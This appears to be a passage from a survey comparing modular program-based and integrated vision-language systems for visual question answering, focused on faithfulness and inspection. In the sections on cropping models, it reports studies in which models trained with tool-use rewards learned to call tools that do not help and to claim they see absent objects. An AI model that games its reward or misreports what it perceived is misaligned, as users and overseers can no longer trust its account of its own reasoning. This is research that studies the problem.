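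Surís and colleagues write that their approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction". This is true in that Python computes the answer from values a reader can see. But module-wise faithfulness measures whether those values match the picture, which the approach does not guarantee. Surís and colleagues had no labels for the intermediate outputs, so they tested each module by replacing its output with an uninformative default, such as the entire image for "find", and measuring how much accuracy fell. This test shows how much a module contributes to the answers but not how often its output is correct.

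There is some evidence that people can use the visible steps. Gupta and Kembhavi showed users VisProg's intermediate results on two tasks other than VQA, and the users reworded instructions that had failed. One user replaced "item" with "kitchen appliance", which gave the detector a better description. The rewording raised the F1 score for naming people and objects in pictures from 63.7 to 75.7, and accuracy on image editing from 59.8% to 66.4%. These users corrected the system, rather than only rating it and predicting its behavior as in the Stack-NMN study. But no comparison group saw only the final result, so some of the gain may have come from trying again.

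### Code that runs but misreads the question

Gupta and Kembhavi also inspected about 100 VisProg answers on GQA by hand. Wrong programs were the most common cause of error, affecting 16% of the samples. In *VDebugger*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2024) similarly checked ViperGPT-style programs on three datasets. They attributed between 49% and 62% of the errors to the program and most of the rest to the vision models.

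One example is the question "Do the skiers wear jackets of the same color?" The program found the skiers and correctly recorded two different jacket colors, but its last line returned "yes". The code was valid, so Python reported no error. Checking for crashes is therefore a poor way to detect wrong answers. In a separate test of ViperGPT on GQA, only 2% of the programs failed to finish.

A wrong program can still give the right answer. Wu and colleagues examined 100 programs per dataset that had given the right answer and found that 16% were wrong on GQA and 40% on NLVR2, whose true-or-false answers are easier to get right by luck. *ViUniT* (2024) reports a figure of 33% on visual reasoning benchmarks.

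Most of these figures come from GPT-3, Codex and CodeLlama, which are much worse at programming than the language models of 2026. Some errors persist in newer models. In one example from *No Labels, No Problem*, Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, ignored the requirement that a shelf be below a sink. The paper also found that language models fail to account for basic facts about perception, such as distant objects looking smaller.

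Better programming cannot make up for necessary information that the question leaves out. Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023), in *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*, give the example "Which position will the red jacket most likely finish in?", asked about a picture of a ski race. To answer, a system has to recognize the race, find the racers, work out which way they are going, and determine the red jacket's place among them. A language model given only the question lacks the information that the picture shows a race.

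### How much of ViperGPT's accuracy comes from BLIP-2

ViperGPT's programs can also avoid decomposing the question. In one example that Surís and colleagues put in the prompt, the program asks BLIP-2 the original question, "Is there a backpack to the right of the man?", if "find" returns no man. In another, they tell Codex to ask directly what is in front of a horse, because the question contains a spatial relation. The prompt for OK-VQA, a dataset whose questions require outside knowledge, includes a program that works step by step, also asks BLIP-2 the whole question, and then combines the two guesses. In all these cases, a single model does some or all of the reasoning that the program was supposed to make visible.

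Khandelwal and colleagues tried to separate BLIP-2's contribution from the program's. ViperGPT's designers had originally chosen a different set of modules for each dataset, whereas BLIP-2 is the same model for every dataset. Khandelwal and colleagues therefore gave ViperGPT all of its image modules on every dataset. The table uses each dataset's usual scoring, and the last column is the average difference from BLIP-2.

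| System | GQA | OK-VQA | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, run again | 41.9% | 40.8% | – |
| ViperGPT, modules chosen for each dataset | 48.1% | 51.9% | +8.7 points |
| ViperGPT, same modules for every dataset | 44.0% | 37.2% | −0.8 points |

They concluded that ViperGPT's reported advantage came from choosing modules for each task. The experiment supports this, with two reservations. Surís and colleagues' prompts for each dataset were not public, so the last row differs from the row above in prompts as well as modules. BLIP-2 also scored lower here than the 44.7% on GQA and 45.9% on OK-VQA in its original report. Against those scores, the original ViperGPT's average lead was only 4.7 points.

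Khandelwal and colleagues then removed BLIP-2 from ViperGPT, and in another version kept only BLIP-2. For these comparisons they used a language model to judge whether an answer meant the same as the correct one, because exact matching marks "riding a horse" as wrong when the expected answer is "horseback riding". A-OKVQA is a successor to OK-VQA that also requires common sense. The table gives the higher score where they tested two prompts for the version with only BLIP-2.

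| System | VQA v2 | GQA | OK-VQA | A-OKVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 alone | 64.8% | 51.1% | 59.5% | 63.5% |
| ViperGPT, all modules | 63.9% | 52.6% | 57.1% | 61.7% |
| ViperGPT without BLIP-2 | 55.0% | 46.9% | 49.6% | 44.9% |
| ViperGPT with only BLIP-2 | 64.4% | 47.8% | 53.8% | 57.8% |

With BLIP-2 as its only module, ViperGPT kept 95% of its accuracy on average. But this version did worse than BLIP-2 alone on all four datasets, including GQA, whose questions are designed to require several steps, so breaking a question into smaller questions for the same model did not help. The full system beat BLIP-2 only on GQA, by 1.5 points, and the comparison with the last row suggests that this lead came from the detector and the other modules. Even the last row may overstate the value of decomposition, since many of its programs passed the question to BLIP-2 in a single step.

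When a language model judged the answers, ViperGPT kept 84% of its accuracy without BLIP-2, which Khandelwal and colleagues regard as a sign that having several modules makes the system robust. But under the usual exact-match scoring, removing BLIP-2 reduced accuracy from 37.2% to 7.7% on OK-VQA and from 39.5% to 4.9% on A-OKVQA. Exact matching is probably too strict, because the researchers agreed with the judge in 93% of the cases where the two scoring methods disagreed. However, they checked this on answers from other versions of the system, and the judge was the same language model that ViperGPT uses for outside knowledge.

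ViperGPT scored 52.9% on the multiple-choice version of A-OKVQA and BLIP-2 scored 26.2%, but BLIP-2's low score is probably due more to how it chose among the options than to its vision. BLIP-2 answered 63.5% of the questions correctly when it could write its own answers. On the multiple-choice version, it picked the option to which it gave the highest probability as text, while ViperGPT's program received the list of options and a language model then matched the program's output to the closest one. On multiple-choice science questions, ViperGPT scored 36.0% and BLIP-2 37.0%.

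The researchers also tested whether decomposition needs code. They tried an alternative called successive prompting, in which a language model asks BLIP-2 one question at a time in plain English and uses each answer to choose the next question. To find out whether the food a woman was preparing had been fried, the language model first asked what was in the image. BLIP-2 answered that a person was making a salad, so the language model asked whether the lettuce had been fried. BLIP-2 answered "no", which became the final answer.

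On questions without answer options, successive prompting kept 92% of the accuracy of ViperGPT with only BLIP-2. It did better on multiple-choice questions, scoring 63.0% against 58.9% on A-OKVQA and 64.6% against 47.7% on science questions. Unlike a program written in advance, it can change its approach after learning what is in the picture. However, its reasoning is harder to check, because a language model draws the conclusion, which may not follow from BLIP-2's replies.

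### Assumptions that enter through the program

A program may include assumptions that come from neither the question nor the picture. Surís and colleagues asked for the car in the correct lane and added a comment saying where the photograph was taken. Codex wrote a program that looks for a car to the right of the image's center for the United States and to the left for the United Kingdom. Surís and colleagues present this adaptation to context as a strength. Codex's knowledge of traffic rules also determined the answer, since it was not told which side people drive on. Without the comment, the question cannot be answered, but a program would still have to choose a side. Both programs also assume that the middle of the road is in the middle of the picture.

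A reader can find assumptions like these in the code, but those that enter through a module are harder to see. Another of ViperGPT's programs looks for a drink without alcohol by having BLIP-2 name each drink and then asking GPT-3 whether a drink of that name contains alcohol. GPT-3 never receives the picture, so if BLIP-2 calls a bottle of alcohol-free beer "beer", GPT-3 will probably give the wrong answer.

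Khandelwal and colleagues mention that ViperGPT sometimes outputs fixed text from the program rather than the result of a module. This may be legitimate, as when a program returns "no" because the detector found no backpack. But a language model could also write "yellow" into a program about a banana without calling a vision model, thus answering from the question alone, like the question-only path of the 2015 NMN. Running ViperGPT on blank images would show how many questions it can answer this way.

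The examples in the prompt also introduce assumptions. Several of ViperGPT's examples include a comment that the question assumes only one object of a kind, and the program then uses the first one the detector returns. When Khandelwal and colleagues added example programs written for each dataset to the version with only BLIP-2, average accuracy on VQA v2, GQA and OK-VQA rose by about 2 points. Accuracy on A-OKVQA, whose questions are more varied, fell from 57.8% to 47.2%.

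The vision-language models used as modules have their own biases. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) tested such models on word completion and found that expectations learned from text can reduce the benefit of the visual evidence a model has picked up.

These examples show how assumptions can get into programs, but not how often they lead to wrong answers. Researchers could test this directly by running the programs on pictures where the usual assumption fails, such as a picture of two men when the question suggests one, and counting how many programs still answer correctly.

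### Checking the program and the answer

VDebugger looks for errors by running the program and recording how each line changes the variables. A trained language model called the critic reads this record, judges whether the program is correct, and marks the part that seems wrong. A second model, the refiner, rewrites only that part. In the skier example, the record shows two colors but the answer "yes", and this contradiction leads the critic to the last line.

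To train these models, Wu and colleagues took programs that had given the right answer and automatically introduced errors into them until they gave a wrong one, which produced 47,700 pairs. When a small version of CodeLlama wrote the programs, debugging raised accuracy on GQA from 43.1% to 46.3%. Without debugging, the programs were slightly less accurate than the integrated model they called, which scored 44.7%. Simply prompting CodeLlama to debug its own programs made them worse.

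The critic correctly judged 67% to 81% of programs, depending on the dataset, but the refiner repaired only 10% to 57% of the wrong ones. Debugging increased computing time by 56%, mostly from running the revised programs. Neither model receives the image, so they can detect a perceptual error only if it produces values that look inconsistent or implausible.

*ViUniT* adapts the unit test from software development, where programmers check code by running it on inputs with known answers. Each test pairs a generated image with an expected answer. For "Is there a dog left of the sofa?", a test might show a dog to the right of a sofa, with the expected answer "no". A program that ignores position would answer "yes" and fail, even if it had been right about the original photograph.

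*PropTest* (2024) has the language model generate tests for properties of the answer, such as whether it is the right type for the question. When an answer fails, the system can use an integrated model's answer instead. This may raise accuracy, but the program then no longer explains the answer.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language Agent System for Compositional Reasoning*, combined several kinds of checks in VLAgent. As in VisProg, a language model writes a script from examples, and the modules include detectors, VQA models and functions for cropping and counting. VLAgent then makes three checks:

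- A parser looks for modules that do not exist, wrong inputs and some logical errors, and repairs them. For a question about whether two people had the same gender, the original script cropped the image to the first person twice. The repaired script used both people.
- Several detectors or VQA models perform the same step, and the system combines their outputs. In one example, the usual detector mistook a serving tray for a cutting board, but two others found the board.
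- Another model writes a caption for the whole image, and a language model compares the caption with the answer. If they disagree and the caption contains clear evidence, the caption's answer replaces the program's.

On GQA, the system scored 54.4% without these checks, 58.9% with the parser and the caption, and 61.9% with all three. VisProg scored 54.3% in the same tests. Xu and colleagues did not report a score for the parser alone, so their results do not show that better programs caused the improvement. The parser took less than 2 milliseconds per question, and the caption check took about four seconds. Total time per question rose from 3.24 to 7.54 seconds, or to 5.10 seconds when the system prepared the caption while the program was running.

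The caption check has the same drawback as the fallback in *PropTest*, because a reader who sees only the script and its boxes cannot tell where a replaced answer came from. Some integrated models, which use no program, were more accurate than VLAgent on GQA, with Phi-3.5 scoring 72.7% and MiniCPM-V-4.5 scoring 70.8%. On NLVR2, however, VLAgent scored 74.1% and Phi-3.5 scored 64.5%.

ViperGPT's scores on GQA show how much such comparisons depend on the implementation. Surís and colleagues reported 48.1%, Khandelwal and colleagues 44.0%, and Xu and colleagues 35.5%. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is larger than most improvements reported for newer systems.

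### Checks inside each step

The programs above use the detector's output without checking it. If a picture contains no elephant, a detector searching for one may still draw a box around a gray rock, and every later step will treat the rock as an elephant. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026) built *VIRO*, a system whose steps check their own output and can stop the program. *VIRO* locates the object that a phrase describes, so the results below do not measure VQA, but VQA programs use the same kind of detection step.

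VIRO's "find" step first has a detector propose boxes for a label l. It then uses CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, to compare the label with a fixed list of K common categories. For the cropped image Iⱼ in box j, the score is

S(l | Iⱼ) = (1/K) Σₖ exp(sim(Iⱼ, l)/τ) / [exp(sim(Iⱼ, l)/τ) + exp(sim(Iⱼ, cₖ)/τ)]

where cₖ is one of the common categories, sim is CLIP's similarity and τ is a constant. Each term is the probability that the crop shows l rather than cₖ, and the score is the average of these probabilities. The table gives invented similarities for two boxes that a detector has labeled "elephant", with τ set to 0.01.

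| Crop | elephant | person | car | dog | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.98 |
| Gray rock | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.50 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the system would keep the elephant and discard the rock. CLIP recognizes some things better than others, so VIRO can use another set of labeled images to set a separate threshold for each label.

Other steps check relations. For "the person to the left of the elephant", the program tests whether any detected person is to the left of an elephant. If a step has no valid object left, the program stops and reports that the picture contains no target.

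Park and colleagues tested this on phrases that match an object in the picture and on phrases that match nothing in it, and balanced accuracy is the average of the two scores. The other systems in the table also have a language model plan the steps. HYDRA and NAVER repeatedly plan or correct themselves while working on an image. The last two columns come from a test in which every picture contained a target.

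| System | Target found | Absence recognized | Balanced accuracy | Programs that failed | Seconds per phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViperGPT | 66.7% | 0.2% | 33.4% | 3.5% | 30.2 |
| HYDRA | 62.8% | 7.5% | 35.2% | 28.5% | 37.1 |
| NAVER | 64.2% | 3.4% | 33.8% | 6.0% | 7.7 |
| VIRO | 71.9% | 50.2% | 61.1% | 0.1% | 12.9 |

When nothing matched the phrase, the older systems almost always returned a box, and VIRO still did so about half the time. These phrases describe people. On phrases about other objects, VIRO's balanced accuracy was 56.9%. VIRO's low failure rate comes partly from its limited set of operations and partly from a validator that sends faulty programs back to the language model for correction.

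VIRO's extra checks account for only a small part of its improvement. The detector alone had a balanced accuracy of 40.0%. Running a program without the extra checks raised this to 56.8%, probably because a program has to find everything the phrase mentions and can stop if something is missing. The check on relations added only 0.2 points, and the CLIP check another 4.1. With separate thresholds, the CLIP check raised the share of absent targets that VIRO recognized from 39.3% to 50.2%, but lowered the share of present targets that it found from 74.6% to 71.9%.

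Writing the program takes most of VIRO's 12.9 seconds, and running it takes only 0.7. A robot searching 100 pictures for the same object can reuse the program, so the whole search would take about 83 seconds at these speeds. NAVER plans again for every picture and would take about 770 seconds.

An integrated model can also report that nothing matches, if the prompt allows it. Qwen2.5-VL-72B correctly reported only 3.1% of absent targets as missing, but this rose to 47.3% after Park and colleagues told it to return an empty list when there was no object. With that instruction, it found 91.7% of the targets that were present, far more than VIRO. Forced answers therefore occur in integrated models as well as in programs, and the older systems may be weak partly because they never had the option to return nothing.

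*VisualCoding* (2026) develops one program for a whole family of tasks by running it on labeled examples and revising it after mistakes. It then looks for a rule for when to trust the program, and accepts only rules that were right often enough on a minimum number of training examples. To see whether a rule depends too much on particular tasks, it leaves out one task at a time and tests the rule on that task. These rules give the user a reason to trust some answers more than others, but the method needs labeled answers, which VisProg and ViperGPT had avoided.

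*Vis2State* (2026) has the model write a description of the objects, relations and constraints in a problem before a program uses it, much as NS-VQA worked from a table of objects. A person can inspect and correct this description. In tests on four benchmarks, changing the description provided evidence that the programs use it.

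## What integrated transformers offer in accuracy and inspection

Integrated models have matched or beaten most NMNs on CLEVR and GQA since 2017. They have no program to read, so researchers inspect them by mapping their attention, tracing their answers back to parts of the image, analyzing their internal features, and reading the reasoning that newer models write before they answer. Experiments have often found that, as with neural modules, the visible steps may have little to do with the answer.

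### CLEVR without programs

Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, built an integrated network for CLEVR that learns only from images, questions and answers. Its FiLM layers multiply each channel F of the image features by one number and add another:

output = γF + β

In FiLM, a recurrent network reads the question and computes a scale γ and a shift β for every channel in each of four blocks of layers. It can switch a channel off by setting both to zero. The Find module in an NMN also rescales features, but it uses one word at a time and runs wherever the program places it, whereas FiLM's layers use the whole question and always run in the same order.

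Hudson and Manning introduced MAC in *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* (2018). At each of its 12 steps, the same cell uses words from the question to select part of the image, then updates a memory. The last column of the table gives accuracy on questions that crowd workers wrote about CLEVR images, after further training on about 18,000 such questions.

| System | Gold programs | CLEVR | Crowd workers' questions |
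|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues' NMN | 18,000 | 95.4% | 66.6% |
| Same | 700,000 | 96.9% | – |
| FiLM | none | 97.7% | 75.9% |
| MAC | none | 98.9% | 81.5% |
| Meta Module Network | 700,000, plus scene graphs | 99.2% | – |

The best modular and integrated systems score almost equally on CLEVR but differ on questions written by crowd workers. On those questions, MAC scored 15 points higher than Johnson and colleagues' NMN, while NS-VQA, with its exact executor, did no better than the NMN. MAC has no fixed list of functions, which may explain its lead. It correctly answered questions such as "What color is the object that is a different size?", although CLEVR's own questions do not require that kind of reasoning.

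MAC also needed less training, passing in 9.5 hours the accuracy that FiLM had taken four days to reach. With a tenth of the training questions, MAC scored 85.5%, while FiLM, Johnson and colleagues' NMN and a stacked attention network scored between 49% and 55%. The NMN had gold programs, but these did not help it learn from fewer questions and answers.

### GQA on the same test questions

The next table compares systems on GQA's official test set.

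| System | Design | Extra training material | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | integrated | none | 54.1% |
| NMN, 2015 design | modular | programs | 55.7% |
| MCAN | integrated | none | 58.0% |
| LXMERT | integrated | 9.18 million image-sentence pairs | 60.3% |
| Meta Module Network | modular | programs and scene graphs | 60.8% |
| Liu, Peng and colleagues' 2024 system | modular | programs and scene graphs | 61.3% |

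The difference in accuracy between LXMERT and the Meta Module Network is too small to favor either design, and each used training material that the other lacked. On GQA's development questions, Chen and colleagues' Meta Module Network scored 60.4% with labels for its intermediate steps and 58.1% without them, compared with 57.4% for MCAN. Tan and Bansal report that LXMERT scored 60.0% with its full pretraining and 56.2% when only its language part started from a pretrained model. The extra training material therefore mattered more than whether the network had modules.

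LXMERT's pretraining took ten days on four graphics cards, but other researchers can reuse the trained model. Step labels, by contrast, require scene graphs, which people have to annotate for each new set of photographs. Fully symbolic execution depends even more on the scene description. When Chen and colleagues tried NS-VQA's approach on GQA, it scored only about 30%.

The table omits Aissa and colleagues' NMNs because their scores were obtained using gold programs and GQA's unbalanced questions. Programs can also help an integrated model. Aissa and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Kervadec and colleagues used programs as additional training labels for LXMERT, which then needed fewer training examples and did better on GQA-OOD.

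Newer integrated models are considerably more accurate. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) tested ten openly available vision-language models with 7 to 35 billion parameters, which averaged 81.7% on 1,000 questions from GQA's balanced validation set. This score cannot be compared with those in the table, because the researchers chose questions about an object's color, material, state or pose, which need little multi-step reasoning. The same models averaged 86.8% on questions about charts, most of which require several steps, and 95.3% on mathematics problems shown as images. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj wrote in late 2025 that models such as Gemini 3 Pro were rapidly saturating visual reasoning benchmarks.

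### Attention maps and attribution

Hudson and Manning offered MAC's attention maps as evidence that it reasons transparently. In one example, MAC attended to a green ball, then to the red cylinder left of it, and finally to the yellow cylinder that the question was about. It did not attend to other red objects. But Hudson and Manning selected their examples. In Hu and colleagues' 2018 study, seeing MAC's steps barely helped people predict its mistakes.

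In a transformer, a single layer's attention map can be misleading because earlier layers have already mixed information between positions. Attention rollout combines the maps from several layers. It adds a term to each map for the information that each position keeps, rescales the weights to sum to one, and multiplies the resulting matrices together. For example, if there are two image patches and two identical layers, the rescaled weights might have patch 1 keep 80% of its own information and take 20% from patch 2 in each layer, while patch 2 keeps 90% and takes 10% from patch 1. Patch 2 then accounts for 20% of patch 1 after one layer and 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 34% after both. Rollout still leaves out what the network computes between attention layers.

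A model can also attend to the right object without using what is there. Lyu and colleagues inserted false statements about objects, such as a wrong color, into models' written reasoning. Models that accepted the false statement still attended to the object in the picture. Adjusting the models' attention as they generated text did not solve the problem.

Attribution methods start from the answer and estimate how much each image region or word contributed to it. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes a 2021 method by Chefer and colleagues that passes relevance backward through the attention layers connecting image and text. Attribution is harder when a model writes out its reasoning, because a region may influence a sentence that later influences the answer. The paper's own method, VTRACE, therefore estimates how information spreads through the whole response.

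Attribution maps are estimates, so researchers check them by intervening in the network. Causal tracing changes internal representations and measures the effect on the output. *Where To Look?* (2026) uses it to test whether the parts of the image representation that influence an answer match the regions needed to answer the question. Even a perfect match would not show what the model did with those regions. The paper therefore adds a task that tests whether the image encoder preserves a string's structure. The model must follow the string, whose appearance changes but whose path stays the same.

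### Probes and circuits

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's internal vectors. If a probe can identify a dog as black from the vector for the dog's image region, that vector contains the color information. But the model may not use that information and may still answer "white". Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) therefore class probing as a correlational method in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*.

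Some modular systems also need something like a probe. The modules of the Meta Module Network pass each other vectors of 512 numbers. A small additional network converts each vector into weights over image boxes, which can be compared with the training labels, but the next module receives the vector rather than the weights. On held-out questions, the box with the highest weight was correct 59% of the time, and only 44% of the time for steps that find a related object. The network's steps are therefore less transparent than its program suggests.

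Circuit analysis tries to establish which internal features produce an output. Yang and colleagues applied it to Gemma-3-4B, an openly available vision-language model:

1. They trained a transcoder for each of the language model's 34 feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. A transcoder imitates a layer's output using a large set of features, of which only the 48 strongest are active at a time.
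2. They looked for the images and texts that activated each feature most, and used these to work out what it represents.
3. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. They kept the attention patterns fixed, so that a contribution is simply the feature's activation multiplied by a weight.
4. Human experts grouped related features into a simplified diagram, the circuit.

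If a "black fur" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4 toward the word "black", it adds 1.2 to that word's score. A transcoder does not reproduce its layer exactly, so the graph includes the difference as an error term, which has no interpretation.

Yang and colleagues then changed the activations of selected features, or copied part of one circuit into another, and report that the resulting changes in output confirm the circuits' causal role. They also found that features combining appearance with meaning occur only in the higher layers. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that words with visual content, such as nouns and adjectives in captions, depend on a few image regions.

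These experiments can show that a feature affects the output, which a readable program alone cannot show. But Yang and colleagues ran them on a copy of the model in which transcoders replaced the original layers, and judged the effects by inspecting the outputs rather than by measuring accuracy over a large test set. Each graph also explains only one prompt and needs an expert to interpret it, whereas an NMN produces a program for every question without that work.

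### Written reasoning

Many current vision-language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Relational Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes the process in two steps:

r = generate(x, q)

y = generate(x, r, q)

Here x is the image, q the question, r the reasoning and y the answer. The image is still an input in the second step, so the model can reach its answer without relying on its reasoning. In a strict modular system, the last module receives only what earlier modules pass to it. The paper aims for a similar restriction in integrated models by structuring the reasoning and forcing the generated answer to depend on it.

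Lyu and colleagues put their false statements at the start of a model's reasoning to test whether it would use the image to correct them. In one example, Kimi-VL correctly answered that a cap was black, but answered "red" when its reasoning began with a statement that the cap was red. The table covers only questions that a model had answered correctly both without an added sentence and with a true one. The neutral sentence made no claim about the image. In the last column, a text description replaced the image.

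| Material | Correct after a neutral sentence | Correct after a false sentence | Followed the false sentence | Correct after a false sentence, with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA photographs | 94.3% | 49.8% | 46.0% | 86% |
| Charts | 96.0% | 69.1% | 19.8% | 79% |
| Mathematics | 93.6% | 77.6% | 14.3% | 87% |

On photographs, Gemma-4-26B recovered from 84% of the false sentences and ERNIE-4.5-VL from 16%. Average recovery was 47.5% even on questions that a model had originally answered with a probability above 0.99, so uncertainty about the picture does not explain the failures. Recovery was lower still when the false sentence began "Looking at the image". Lyu and colleagues found that when models followed a false statement, their reasoning almost never included any doubt about it.

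The experiment shows that written reasoning can influence the answer, and that a sentence about the image may be false even when the model could have answered correctly from the image alone. Readers therefore have to check each sentence against the image. Because the researchers wrote the false sentences, the results do not show how often models make such errors themselves. Asking the models to check their reasoning made them reject true statements too. Training them on examples of recovering from false statements worked better, and it still helped when the false statement was worded differently.

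The reasoning can also leave out what influenced the answer. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) gave models misleading cues in text and images. The models rarely mentioned subtle image cues, even when they had been specially trained to reason. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) asks models to describe the differences between two images and distinguishes failures to perceive a difference from reasoning that does not match what the model perceived. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) notes that, at the final step, an answer may follow misleading text even though the image supports a different one, so it tries to repair the answer without changing the reasoning.

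### Models that crop and zoom

Some integrated models can crop and zoom in on an image. The model writes the coordinates of a region, and the enlarged crop is added to its input. It can then answer or request another crop. Thyme, for example, writes code for its image operations. The calls form a readable trace, as VisProg's steps do, but the model chooses each call after receiving the previous result instead of writing the whole program first.

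*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* tested six such models on five benchmarks. The table shows their accuracy on V*, whose questions concern small details in large images. The third column gives accuracy when the tool returned a random part of the image instead of the requested one. The last column gives the share of runs with effective tool use, which the paper measured for four models. Tool use counted as effective if the model was not already almost certain of the answer, at least one crop helped, and the model stopped requesting crops in time.

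| Model | Without tools | With tools | With random crops | Effective tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 7.9% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | – |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | – |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 20.9% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 45.0% |

DeepEyes answered equally well with irrelevant crops, so its calls are weak evidence of how it reached its answers. The Qwen3-VL models and Mini-o3 did respond to the crops, and often detected that a crop was not the one they had requested and tried again until they reached the limit on calls. This accounts for part of their large drops in accuracy. When the researchers forced them to answer at the limit, accuracy improved but remained well below normal.

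To measure the effect of a single call, the researchers calculated the correct option's lead, which is its probability minus that of the strongest wrong option. They subtracted the lead after a random crop from the lead after the real one. For DeepEyes, the lead rose by an average of 0.412 after a real crop and 0.359 after a random one, so a random crop produced about 87% of the increase. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 0.200 and 0.001, so nearly all the benefit came from the crop's content.

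A run does not count as effective if the model was almost certain before its first call, which helps explain why the shares of effective use are low. For 64% of Qwen3-VL-8B's calls, the correct option's lead was already above 0.95. Such calls may be unnecessary without being misleading, since a person who is sure of an answer may also take a closer look to confirm it.

In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested how much crops and the text around them influence the answers of DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner. In one test they replaced the crops with regions that barely overlapped the originals, and in another they introduced errors into the text. Changing the text affected accuracy much more. They attribute this, as the FaithEyes study does, to rewards for using the cropping tool whether or not it helps. Their alternative also rewards crops that are as small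 as possible while still sufficient to answer the question on their own.

A model may also misdescribe what a crop contains. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the first crop with one that did or did not contain the relevant object, then examined what the model wrote next.

| Model | Denied an object that was there | Claimed an object that was not there | Correct overall |
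|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% | 50.0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% | 70.8% |
| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% | 55.2% |
| FaithTWI, Zhao and colleagues' model | 8.7% | 2.2% | 94.5% |

DeepEyes almost always answered that the object was visible, so its answer did not show whether the crop contained it. CodeV's training rewarded it for cropping the correct region, but it usually answered that the object was absent. A correct crop therefore does not guarantee a correct description of it.

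Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes' training to find out how this develops. During training, the model's accuracy on V* without tools rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, while the rate at which it claimed to see absent objects rose from 51.7% to 100%. They suspect that many training questions do not require zooming, so the model earns its reward even if it ignores the crop. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) likewise found that most of the improvement from such training comes from better answers without the tool.

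FaithTWI trains on questions for which the correct crop helps the current version of the model:

accuracy with the correct crop − accuracy without it ≥ δ

where δ is a minimum improvement. If the model answers a question correctly 40% of the time from the whole image and 90% of the time with the crop, the question is useful for training. Once the model reaches 90% without the crop, the question drops out. The training also included questions whose evidence the researchers had hidden, which the model should decline to answer. Accuracy on V* rose from 78.5% for the original model to 90.1%, so more faithful descriptions did not require a loss of accuracy. With its own crops instead of the controlled ones, FaithTWI still claimed to see the object in 18.2% of crops that missed it.

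Some models generate intermediate images instead of cropping the original. *VBVR-Pro* (2026) found that removing or corrupting one of these images disrupted later steps more than removing or contradicting the accompanying text did. But after further training on such images, a model may no longer need them to answer. In *SelfThinker* (2026), removing the additional image lowered the accuracy of ThinkMorph-7B on visual search from 45.9% to 39.7%, while the SelfThinker model, which had learned from such images, scored 99.0% with one and 98.9% without.

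### Four designs compared

Systems that share a design differ in the labels they need, especially symbolic executors. *Multimodal Intelligence* (2019) says NS-CL can learn without labels for its individual components, which is true of all of them except the detector. In the table, "verifying" means checking something without trusting the system's own account.

| System | What a person can read | What a person can verify | Labels it needs |
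|---|---|---|---|
| 2015-style NMN | program and attention maps | the program against the question, and the maps against the image; a module's general behavior only by testing it on many images | answers; a ready-made parser supplies the programs, but handles complex questions poorly |
| Symbolic executor | program, list of objects or scene graph, and the result of each step | the rules, once for all questions; the scene description against each image | object labels or boxes, and usually some gold programs |
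| Program written by a language model | code, returned values and image crops | the code against the question, and the values against the image; not how a pretrained model reached its reply to a sub-question | a few example programs or a description of the functions; the vision models have already had their own training |
| Integrated transformer | attention maps, written reasoning and tool calls | statements and crops against the image; their effect on the answer only by experiments on the model | answers, usually after pretraining on image-text pairs; no programs |
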